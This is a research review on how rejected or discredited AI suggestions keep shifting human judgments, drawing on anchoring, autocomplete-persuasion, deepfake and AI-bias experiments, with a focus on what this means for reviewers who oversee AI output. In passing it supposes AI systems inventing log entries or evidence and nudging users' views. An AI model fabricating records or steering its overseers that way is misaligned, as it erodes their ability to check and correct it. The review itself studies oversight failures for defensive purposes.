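The starting point can also be a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated, but not nearly far enough.

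The main competing explanation is that a number affects which facts come to mind. Chapman and Johnson (1999) argue in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* that an anchor makes people think more readily of features it shares with the thing they are judging, and less readily of features that set the two apart. For example, someone who wonders whether the African share could be 65% may think of how many countries there are in Africa, while someone who wonders about 10% may think of all the members from Europe, Asia and Latin America. Both recall true facts, but they draw on different samples of what they know.

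*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* found no sign that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. This is evidence against the first account, specifically the version in which people move step by step and check each value until one seems acceptable. People may still adjust too little in some cases, and the multiplication example is hard to explain in any other way.

Selective recall also fits the judge-advisor experiment better than insufficient adjustment does. A judge would naturally start from her own first estimate, so if she adjusted too little, she would give the advice too little weight. Selective recall can explain why she moves towards a number she has no wish to use, since she only has to consider briefly whether it could be right.

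The two accounts differ on what would help a reviewer. If she stops adjusting too soon, she should move further from the AI's number. If the number has changed which facts she remembers, she can only guess how much further to move, and she would do better to look for the facts she has overlooked. The second problem resembles belief perseverance, because she can't undo the number's influence by checking whether the facts she remembers are true.

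### Advice that comes with a warning that it is useless

In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) tested something much closer to discredited advice than a number from a wheel of fortune, which doesn't come from an adviser and isn't offered as an answer to the question. In four judge-advisor experiments, they introduced the advice as useless, and judges still systematically moved their estimates towards it.

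This was an unusual result, because research on advice had mostly found that people take too little of it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. People moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested high quality, 37% when it was neutral and 32% when it suggested low quality. If the adviser's estimate is independent and as good as their own, people should normally move about 50%, because the average of the two estimates is usually more accurate than either.

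The low-quality advisers behind the 32% figure were typically people such as novices. A sensible judge would give some weight to a novice's estimate of the distance between two cities, so the figure doesn't show that people are unable to ignore bad advisers. Advice that carries no information should get a weight of zero, and any systematic movement towards it is too much, which is why Schultze and colleagues could identify overuse where other studies could not.

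In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* ("The overuse of invalid advice"), Schultze (2010) told judges that the numbers they would see were randomly generated by a computer and had no validity. The judges gave these numbers less weight than advice from supposedly competent advisers, but still gave them some weight.

The judges may have used the numbers partly because they did not fully believe the warning. A judge who estimates a distance at 800 kilometers and then sees 850 may suspect that the number isn't really random and decide to use it. The dissertation attributes part of the overuse to misjudging the quality of the advice in this way, and the rest to selective recall combined with a tendency to look for evidence that a number is right and neglect evidence that it is wrong.

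Schultze and colleagues therefore controlled for intentional use of the advice in the 2017 experiments, and people still shifted their estimates towards the useless advice. This is their most important result for oversight, because it bears on whether better warnings would help. A more convincing warning would solve the problem if people shifted only because they secretly thought the advice might be good, but people who shift unintentionally can accept the warning completely and still end up closer to the number.

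They also found that the anchoring part of the movement did not depend on the quality of the advice. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that judges move 35% of the way towards a competent adviser, of which 30 points are deliberate and 5 are anchoring. When they learn that the adviser is useless, the deliberate part should fall to zero, but the 5 points of anchoring remain. The grant reviewer, whose own score was 5 and who saw a 9, would still move by 0.2 of a point. Telling people that advice is worthless could therefore remove most of its influence, but not all of it.

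How much this matters in practice depends on how large the anchoring part is. A shift can be systematic, meaning that it doesn't cancel out across judges and questions, and still be very small. A shift of a fifth of a point would hardly ever change whether a single application is funded. It could matter if a funder used the same faulty assistant for thousands of applications near the cutoff, because all the errors would follow the assistant's scores.

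*Advice taking under uncertainty* supports the main finding with a different comparison. In four experiments, participants saw the same information presented either as advice or as an arbitrary anchor. They gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still systematically affected their final judgments. How far participants moved was related to their confidence when they thought the number was advice, but not when they thought it was arbitrary. This suggests that they moved towards the arbitrary numbers even though they did not regard them as informative.

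In these experiments, it made no difference whether the advice supposedly came from a person or a computer, so there is little reason to think that people are immune to useless numbers from machines. Advice had more influence when it was about the item that participants were judging. An AI's score for a grant application is about that application, so it may influence a reviewer more than a number from a wheel would, even if the reviewer later learns that the score is worthless.

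People may also discount useless advice in the wrong way. In *Metacognitive myopia in a novel paradigm combining advice taking*, Scholten, Fiedler and Hütter gave 159 people valid and invalid price quotations from two construction firms and asked them to estimate the cost of building a house. Participants tried to process the invalid quotations and correct for them later, instead of ignoring them. That strategy is risky because, as Wilson and Brekke argued, people can't tell how large a correction to make.

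The "metacognitive myopia" in the title is the idea that people respond well to the information in front of them but are poor at monitoring whether they should use it. Fiedler, Hütter and colleagues (2019) had earlier applied this idea to misleading advice in *Metacognitive myopia and the overutilization of misleading advice*. The idea would explain why a reviewer who can say exactly what is wrong with a score might still let it influence her judgment.

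### Pathologists who estimated twice

The judges in these experiments had no professional stake in the answer, and the advice they received was just a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) instead studied experts using a working AI system. They recruited 28 people who work in pathology. Of these, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. Participants looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumor cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells.

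The experts first made all the estimates alone. Two weeks later, they looked at the same images with the AI's estimates, marks on the cells it had detected, and examples meant to explain its reasoning. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others. These errors were the AI's own rather than invented by Rosbach and colleagues, so they are the kind an overseer would meet in practice.

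With the AI, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average and moved about halfway towards its figures, with a mean weight of 0.51. A regression on all 560 estimates gave a similar result, with a coefficient of 0.55 for the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. So when an expert working alone had rated two images the same, a 10-point difference between the AI's estimates went with a 4.4-point difference between the expert's final ones.

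When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, the coefficient for the AI was 0.74. When it was further from the truth, the coefficient fell to 0.30 but was still clearly above zero. So the experts could tell good advice from bad to a considerable extent, but the bad advice still seems to have affected them.

These figures probably overstate the AI's influence. The measure behind the 0.51 is a variant of the weight of advice that ignores direction:

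reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The grant reviewer who goes from 5 down to 4 after seeing the AI's 9 would score 1 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 0.17. She would be scored as if she had relied on the AI a little, although she moved away from its answer. An expert who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different answer two weeks later would also get a positive score, whether her answer rose or fell.

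The regression accounts for direction but has a related problem. A second look at an image can bring an expert closer to the truth without any help. Since the AI's estimates also tend to be near the truth, she will seem to have moved towards the AI. This could account for some of the 0.74, and perhaps for a little of the 0.30. The study can't show how much, because it had no group that made both sets of estimates without the AI.

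Time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more. Their average reliance was 0.54 on the half of the images they had only 10 seconds each to assess, and 0.48 on the rest. The regression coefficient for the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. Reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, so the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. Experts also relied on the AI more when they felt confident in the estimate they had made with its help, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that she has resisted a suggestion.

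One type of genetic test needs at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 cases, an expert's estimate moved across that threshold to agree with the AI. Although the AI made the experts more accurate on average, these switches corrected 29 mistakes and created 38.

The 38 new mistakes were split equally between images with a time limit and those without, but the ones experts made under time pressure were worse, with an average error of 28 points compared with 19.

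The experts in this study had good reason to listen to the AI, because nobody told them it was useless and on many images it was better than they were. Most of the movement is therefore not evidence of residual influence. As Collins argues in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, anchoring is better understood as a rule of thumb that sometimes backfires than as a bias in itself. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the experts could not fully disregard inaccurate estimates even when they probably recognized them as less reliable. But they didn't ask the experts which estimates seemed wrong, so some of the 0.30 may come from experts who believed the inaccurate estimates.

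### An AI estimate that the reviewer has thrown out

A reviewer who finds an error in an AI's estimate and rejects it differs from both groups, because the reviewer has worked out independently that the number is wrong. The judges in Schultze and colleagues' experiments were told that the advice was useless before they had any reason to dispute it. The pathologists could examine the AI's work, but they were not told to reject it and may have believed most of what they saw.

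The first study makes it hard to argue that rejecting a number reliably cancels its effect. If people move towards a number they never had a reason to believe, a reviewer can't assume that a number no longer influences her because she has stopped believing it. The pathology study makes it plausible that experts using a real AI are vulnerable too, but its figure of 0.30 can't tell us how large the effect is after rejection. That effect could be much smaller, since a pathologist who had spotted the AI's error would presumably have given its estimate much less weight.

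Finding the error could also protect a reviewer better than hearing that a number is random. On the selective recall account, a number influences people's judgment by bringing to mind facts that support it. A reviewer who has worked out why a 9 is too high has also thought of facts against it, which someone who hears that the 9 was random has no need to do. But the AI's explanation may have given her supporting facts that she would never have thought of herself.

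It also matters when people see the advice. In both studies, people made their own estimate first, so they had a number to return to. A reviewer who opens a file with the AI's score already on the screen has no estimate of her own to return to. Her situation is closer to that of the judges who ruled on the $75,000 motion, who were off by several hundred thousand dollars.

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) found no anchoring in a randomized trial of 108 researchers. Some scored a flawed version of a paper, then saw a corrected version and could revise their scores. The others saw only the corrected version. The flaws lowered the first group's initial scores, but their revised scores were about the same as the second group's.

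The anchor in that trial was the reviewer's own earlier score, and no adviser was involved. Still, once reviewers learned that the reason for their earlier score no longer applied, it had no detectable effect on their revised score. They could see exactly what had changed in the paper, which gave them a concrete reason to raise particular scores. A reviewer who knows only that an AI's score is unreliable has no comparable information about what her own score should be.

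## Do AI suggestions still change opinions and later decisions after people decline or distrust them?

Anchoring research shows that a number can shift people's estimates even when they know it is worthless. But most AI suggestions are sentences, arguments, labels or images, which may affect what people believe or what they later decide without the AI. Several recent experiments have looked for these effects in people who had rejected the AI's output to very different degrees. Some had only kept typing instead of accepting a suggestion, while others knew that the video they were watching was fake.

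### Text that writers did not accept

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write short essays on public issues. Some used an autocomplete assistant that the researchers had programmed to favor one side. In an example from the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants could press tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing their own words.

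In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group wrote without help, another wrote with an assistant that favored testing, and the rest read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without the assistant. Everyone then rated their views on a five-point scale. People who had used the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than people who had written without help. Roughly 30% of participants did not accept a single suggested word, and their views shifted as well (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

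Most of these writers probably didn't disbelieve the suggestions they declined, since about three-quarters of all the people who wrote with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Their shift may therefore be ordinary persuasion, and it is weak evidence about the effect of text that a writer thinks is wrong.

It is also hard to tell how far the people who accepted nothing moved, because the half-point shift is an average for everyone who used the assistant. Williams-Ceci and colleagues randomly assigned the assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its text. Opponents of standardized testing had more reason to decline arguments for it, which would make the decliners look less influenced than they were. People who already had plenty of arguments for testing may also have declined suggestions because they didn't need them, which would make the decliners look more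 influenced than they were.

The second experiment allows a better comparison because the researchers had asked its 1,097 participants for their views weeks earlier. They wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the AI assistant leaned left or right depending on the topic. Those who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while those who wrote without it did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports a shift among people who used none of the suggested text.

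Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried to prevent the effect by telling some participants before the task, and others right after it, that the assistant was biased. Neither warning reduced the shift, which surprised the team because similar measures had worked against misinformation. One possible reason is that the warnings, like most disclaimers in sleeper-effect research, gave people a reason to doubt the source but not its arguments, which may have persuaded them on their merits.

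The arguments alone can't explain the whole effect, however, because people who read them as a list shifted less than people who used autocomplete. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may have changed their opinions to match what they had written, or worked out their opinions from it. The AI's side may also have come to mind more easily. Someone who accepted no suggestions could be influenced through her own essay only if the suggestions had changed what she wrote.

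### How refused text affects what people write

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at how that could happen. They had 19 people write about whether social media is good for society, using an autocomplete assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Right afterwards, they interviewed each writer during a replay of the session, which the interviewer could pause at any suggestion to ask what the writer had thought of it.

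Writers who declined a suggestion did not always disbelieve it. Some disagreed with it, but others wanted to keep their own voice, found the suggestion unoriginal, or had no personal experience of what it described.

Suggestions affected some essays even when the writers disagreed with them. Two participants who disliked the assistant's positive view of social media said its suggestions made them want to argue back. One began answering the AI's points, and the other wrote about the topic of a suggestion but took the opposite side, so both got their subject from the AI even though they resisted its opinion. Similarly, if the assistant flags a study's sample as too small, the grant reviewer may disagree but spend a paragraph explaining why the sample is large enough, when she would otherwise have written about the budget.

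Participants felt in control because they could always refuse or edit the assistant's suggestions. When the interviewer asked one of them whether the AI had influenced his writing, he said he didn't think so, because he had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. But refusing a suggestion keeps its words out of the essay without showing that it had no influence on the writer.

Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment on the same question. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of covering it in their essays. Much of this coverage was text they had accepted from the AI. When the researchers counted only words people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, and each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-written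 words on it.

Some of this association probably arose because the assistant continued what a person had already typed, so someone who had started to write about loneliness would also see more suggestions about loneliness. Self-written text also includes sentences that expand on a suggestion the writer accepted, so the figure of 1.65 doesn't reflect refused suggestions alone. Still, people in the earlier experiment were randomly assigned a critical or a positive assistant, and the essays differed between the two groups, so the suggestions clearly affected what people wrote about. It is less certain how much of this effect came from suggestions they refused, and the best evidence that refused suggestions contributed is what the 19 writers said.

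### A confession that viewers know is fake

A writer who ignores a sentence that an AI suggests may still think it is true. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested material that people had much better reason to reject. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, they showed people a video of someone confessing to wrongdoing and told some of them beforehand that it was a deepfake, a fabricated video made with AI.

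In the first two experiments, a fictional local official named John Carter seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 labeled "impossible to say". Comparing the other viewers' ratings with the control group's directly measures residual influence.

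The third experiment used a deepfake in which a fictional vegan influencer appeared to confess that she had eaten meat. It had no control group of people who never saw the confession. The table below covers only the people who received a warning, watched the deepfake and then said they believed it was fake.

| Experiment | Viewers who believed it was fake | Their average guilt rating | Control group's rating | Believers who judged the person guilty because of the video |
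|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 52 | 0.87 | −0.40 | 53.8% |
| 2 (bribe) | 47 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 44.7% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 30 | 0.67 | none | 50.0% |

About half of the people who believed that the confession was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty. In the control groups, 12.0% and 10.4% gave the video as their reason for thinking Carter guilty. The second experiment's result is less secure than the others, because the difference of 0.72 points was only modestly larger than chance variation would produce (p = 0.036). In the third, people who believed the warning were at least far less convinced than people who saw a real video of the influencer without a warning, whose average was 2.00.

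The warnings did reduce the video's influence substantially. In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning rated Carter's guilt at 2.14 on average. The average was 0.62 among those warned about that specific video and −0.29 in the control group. The warning removed about 63% of the video's effect (1.52 of 2.43 points). These averages include viewers who didn't believe the warning, so they understate its effect on those who did.

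A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered Carter's rating almost as much, to 0.73, though it did not make viewers more likely to think this video was fake. The reminder also lowered his rating among people who saw a real video of the confession, from 2.18 to 1.49. A general warning about AI output could do similar harm if it made overseers doubt the sound parts of that output too.

One reason to be careful with the results for believers is that this group seems to have included people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. These people still had some reason to suspect the person who confessed.

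The other, more serious problem is that Carter doesn't exist, and participants knew almost nothing about him except what the video showed. They may have treated the confession as part of a story, the way people watching a crime film readily call a character guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky admit they can't rule this out, although nothing in participants' written explanations suggested it. An overseer who knows an AI has invented a log entry would usually have other evidence about what happened, so she might find it easier to set the entry aside.

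The results resemble the continued influence effect, even though viewers got the warning before the false information rather than after. More reasons for doubt do not necessarily help. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a follow-up with videos of a supposed witness accusing someone else of a crime. Attacking the witness's credibility did not make a specific warning more effective.

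### Errors that continue after the AI is switched off

An AI's mistakes can affect how people handle new cases, as well as their opinions about the subject of its suggestions. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to judge from images of tissue whether patients had a fictitious disease. Each image was made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended only on which color was more common. For half of the participants, more dark cells than light ones meant that the patient was ill.

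Some participants saw an AI's recommendation above each image. The AI was correct on every sample except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong. These critical samples were harder than the rest, but people without the AI rarely got them wrong. In the first experiment, with 169 students, participants with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it.

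The third experiment tested how people classify samples after the AI is turned off. Each of 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, and the researchers chose at random which came first. The screens clearly showed when the AI was off. People who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong while it was on and 33% wrong after it was off, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. People who started without the AI got only 7% wrong before they had seen any of its recommendations.

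Errors also persisted in the second experiment, but less strongly. Participants misclassified 35% of the critical samples with the AI and 18% after losing it, while people who never had the AI misclassified 5% in that later phase. This comparison is better than the third experiment's because both groups had done the same amount of the task. It suggests that about half of the errors disappeared once the AI was gone. The share of errors that remained varied widely between the two experiments, but in both, people who had used the AI did clearly worse on their own than people who never had it.

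The AI also influenced how people classified samples it had never labeled. Vicente and Matute had people classify some images without the AI, including five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not settle. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of the five, on average, in the direction of its error, compared with 2.7 among people who hadn't used it yet.

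At the end of the third experiment, 80.7% of participants said that they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations. The question was whether they had detected any mistakes at all, so the figure doesn't show that most people recognized the bad advice and adopted it anyway. A participant who caught two wrong recommendations and followed eight others would answer yes, even though she may have believed the AI completely on those eight. She may also have seen the two mistakes as unrelated slips rather than signs of a consistent error.

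The figures still suggest that some people who knew the AI made mistakes went on making the same ones. Suppose the share who noticed was the same in both groups. Even if the other 19.3% had got every critical sample wrong after the AI was off, the people who noticed would have had to get about 17% wrong for the average to reach 33%. That is more than twice the error rate of people who had not yet used the AI. The calculation can't show whether they repeated any particular error they had caught.

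Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking closely at the images while they had the AI, and needed time to start again once it was off. Or they may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels, that samples with slightly more light cells are positive. The second explanation fits the results for evenly split images better, because inattention alone gives people no reason to lean in one direction. A reminder to look carefully might be enough for an inattentive reviewer, but one who has learned the wrong rule needs someone to point it out.

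People who started without the AI made errors on 7% of the critical samples, then on 37% once they had the AI, the same rate as people who had used it from the start. They had already classified 40 images, mostly correctly, so they knew how to do the task. This result counts against the idea that training people without AI makes them resistant to it later. But the recommendation appeared together with each image, and people did not record their own answer first, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging each case first would help. It also didn't include a warning, which Vicente and Matute tested in 2026.

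### First answers that drift towards the AI's

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. They gave their own answer first, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the AI called about 65% of all sets more sad. It had learned from people who gave that answer 53% of the time, and it exaggerated their slight bias.

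Participants changed their answer in 32.7% of trials where the AI disagreed with them. In a separate experiment, people who could change their answer without seeing anyone else's did so only 4.0% of the time, so most of the changes in the AI trials were a response to the AI.

Meanwhile, participants' first answers shifted toward "sad". They called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad before working with the AI, 56.3% while working with it, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they could not have been copying it. People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased than the AI's.

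After reviewing several hundred files with an AI, a reviewer may have picked up its standards. This is a serious problem for any procedure that treats her first judgment of a file as her independent view. The judge-advisor experiment does this, and so does a review process that asks people to score a file before they open the AI's assessment. On the first day, her initial scores may be close to what she would have given without the AI, but later they may not be. Comparing her initial and final scores for the same file would then miss part of the AI's influence.

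The experiment doesn't show which of the AI's answers caused the drift. Participants accepted some and rejected others, and they may have learned only from those they accepted. Glickman and Sharot also didn't ask whether participants who kept their own answer thought the AI was wrong, and they point out that learning from an AI can be rational for someone who believes it is better at the task. The drift is therefore evidence that overruling an AI in most disagreements doesn't keep a person's judgment independent of it, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a single rejected answer.

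People had a poor sense of how much the AI affected them. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. They worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high, and gave each estimate before seeing the algorithm's. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with that algorithm, and their average bias was 5.0 points.

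Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two influenced them equally by two different measures. They may have believed they had discounted the biased algorithm when they hadn't. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so a rule that stopped people from learning anything from an AI would also prevent improvements like this one.

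### How long the influence lasts

These experiments followed people only briefly. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for opinions soon after the writing task, and the classification studies tested people within the same session. The best evidence on how long such effects last comes from an experiment on political deepfakes by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

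The researchers surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over about a week in 2021. Participants saw either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathize with the people who had stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed a moderate Christian Democrat giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Viewers found the deepfakes far less believable than the genuine videos, but they still thought less of both politicians afterwards. A fact-check shown right after the deepfake made people believe it even less but did not repair the politician's reputation.

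By the end of the week, most of the damage had faded. The drop in reputation had been largest among the politicians' own supporters, who had years of other information about them, and that may have helped their opinions recover. The deepfakes did not change people's broader political views. The experiment covered only a week, though, which may be too short for a sleeper effect to appear.

A single deepfake is also a poor model for an overseer's work, because an overseer sees output from the same system every day. Among the Americans, watching the video a second time increased the damage but did not make its claims more believable. The drift that Glickman and Sharot measured also grew from one block of trials to the next. If the effect of one rejected suggestion takes several days to fade and the next suggestion arrives within the hour, the influence could last as long as the overseer keeps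 working with the system. Nobody has yet tested this by following reviewers over months of ordinary work, or by checking how quickly they recover when they stop using the AI.

### Moving towards advice that seems less correct

Unlike most of these studies, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) asked participants what they thought of the particular advice they received. In the study, 240 people with some investing experience ranked three drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and then ranked them again. Afterwards they rated how right the AI's ranking was, from 1 to 7.

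Rahman and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up how many places each company would have to move to turn one ranking into the other. If a participant ranks the companies B, A, C and the AI ranks them A, B, C, then A and B are each one place off and the distance is 2. With three companies, the distance can only be 0, 2 or 4. Movement towards the AI is then

movement = distance before the conversation − distance after it

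A participant who starts at a distance of 2 from the AI's ranking and then adopts it moves by 2. On average, participants started at a distance of 2.65 and moved by about 1.2.

People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it (r = 0.40) but rated it as less correct (r = −0.23). Rahman and colleagues describe this as moving towards a recommendation even while judging it less correct, which sounds like the strongest kind of residual influence.

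The figures support a much weaker conclusion. Someone who already agrees with the AI can't move closer to it, while someone at a distance of 4 has plenty of room, so part of the first correlation is built into the measure. When the researchers looked instead at the fraction of the available distance people moved, it seemed to be about the same whether people had disagreed strongly or only a little. The data were about five times as likely if this fraction was unrelated to people's starting distance as if it was related.

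Most participants had not disbelieved the AI either. They rated its ranking about 5.4 out of 7 on average, well above the midpoint, and disagreement lowered this only modestly. Both correlations also compare people who started at different distances from the AI's ranking, so both could hold even if only people who thought the AI was right moved. To show that people move towards advice they disbelieve, the researchers would have to compare participants who gave the ranking a low rating with a control group that ranked the companies twice without talking to an AI. The experiment had no such control group.

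A comparison between randomly chosen groups gives firmer evidence that people's decisions can shift without their opinion of the advice improving. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, age, income and values. With everyone, it used the same facts about the companies and argued for its assigned ranking. Of those who got the personalized arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. But the two groups gave almost identical ratings of how right the AI's ranking was, at 5.42 and 5.38.

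Unlike most people in the autocomplete experiments, these participants noticed some of the AI's influence. Those who heard the personalized arguments said the AI had influenced them more, averaging 5.20 out of 7 compared with 4.46. Noticing the influence did not stop them from changing their rankings, but they may have had no reason to resist it. Several rankings of the companies were defensible, and a participant could reasonably consider an argument about her own savings relevant to her choice.

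The AI's ranking carried no information about which company was the better investment, because Rahman and colleagues had assigned it in advance by rotating through all six possible orders. The AI would have argued just as hard for any of them. Participants learned this only in the debriefing, after they had given their final ranking. The researchers did not ask them to rank the companies again, so the study did not measure how much of the AI's influence remained after people learned that its recommendation was arbitrary.

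## How much of the remaining influence is a mistake?

Most people in the experiments with AI advice had some reason to listen to it. Even someone who has found a real flaw in an AI's argument may be right to remain partly persuaded of its conclusion, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The grant application may still be excellent even though the applicants never ran the pilot study that the AI credited them with.

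*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzes 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three small language models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of the correct answers came with flawed reasoning. A reviewer who took every flaw as proof of a wrong answer would reject at least half of these models' correct answers.

### What finding a flaw should do to a reviewer's belief

Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions and is right 75% of the time. A reviewer with no view on a question starts at 50%. When the AI answers "yes", she should become 75% confident in "yes". Then she reads its reasoning and finds a flaw. How much confidence she should lose depends on how often such flaws occur in right answers compared with wrong ones.

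Out of 200 answers, the AI gets 150 right and 50 wrong. If the flaw appears in 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, 30 of each contain it. Finding the flaw should therefore return her to 50%, and any remaining lean towards "yes" is a mistake. If the flaw appears in 30% of right answers instead, 45 right answers and 30 wrong ones contain it. The AI is then right in 45 of those 75 cases, so she should stay at 60%. Even after rejecting the AI's reasoning, she is justified in being ten points closer to its answer than if she had never seen it.

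The general rule uses odds, the chance that the AI is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after finding the flaw = odds before × (flaw rate in right answers ÷ flaw rate in wrong answers)

The odds before are 75 ÷ 25, or 3. Multiplying by 20/60 gives 1, which is 50%, and multiplying by 30/60 gives 1.5, which is 60%. Other flaw rates give very different results:

| Flaw rate in right answers | Flaw rate in wrong answers | Justified confidence in the AI's answer |
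|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 33% |

A flaw such as a spelling mistake might be equally common in right and wrong answers, in which case finding it should not change her confidence. With the rates in the bottom row, she should think the AI's answer is more likely wrong than right. If she only went back to 50%, she would match people who had never seen the answer, and so show no residual influence, but her confidence in the answer would still be too high.

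If the overseer knows that the AI answers at random, she should stay at 50%, because the AI is right half the time whatever its reasoning looks like. Any shift is then an error, as it was in the experiments with useless advice.

The same rule applies when overseers have a view of their own, as they usually do. A reviewer who gave "yes" a 20% chance before seeing the AI's answer has odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's answer and its flaw together multiply those odds by 1.5, she ends at 3 to 8, or about 27%. She still thinks the AI is wrong, but she is right to be seven percentage points less sure. This assumes the AI's errors are unrelated to hers. If both relied on the same misleading abstract, the AI's answer should move her less.

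In practice, reviewers seldom know these rates. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* gives an average flaw rate of 58% in right answers. Suppose an AI that was right 75% of the time had that flaw rate. Even if every wrong answer contained a flaw, a reviewer who found one and had no view of her own should still put the chance that the answer was right at about 64% or higher. But the 58% figure counts any reasoning that scored below a set threshold as flawed, and an invented pilot study is probably much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than a typical lapse is. The figure also comes from small models, so it is a poor guide to the systems that most overseers work with.

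### Collins's objection to "anchoring bias"

Collins makes a similar argument about research on AI advice. He mainly criticizes two experiments that Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) presented as evidence of anchoring bias in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. Crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure. In the first experiment's test, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. In the second experiment, on cases the AI got wrong, people who had the AI did worse than people who didn't, which Rastogi and colleagues took as a sign of that bias.

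Collins replies that participants could have avoided this only by ignoring an adviser they had good reason to trust. Using information is not a bias just because it sometimes makes a decision worse. The AI also helped people on the cases it got right, and overall accuracy was about the same with and without it.

The formal model in *Deciding Fast and Slow* supports his point. It defines anchoring bias as giving the AI's output more weight than Bayes' rule allows, by raising the odds from that output to a power β greater than 1. An adviser with 85% accuracy provides odds of 85 ÷ 15, or about 5.7. A participant with no view of her own would be 85% confident in the AI's answer if β were 1, and about 97% confident if β were 2. She would choose that answer either way. The experiments recorded only whether people agreed with the AI, so the results can't distinguish a biased participant from one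 who followed Bayes' rule.

Many other studies have this problem. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, including how reliable the AI is and how the researchers will score the answers. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

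Collins's argument is strong for suggestions that people have declined or disbelieved, but it gives no reason to move towards discredited ones. He accepts that if an irrelevant number affects someone's answer at all, she has not adjusted enough. People who move towards advice they know is useless are therefore making a mistake by his standard too.

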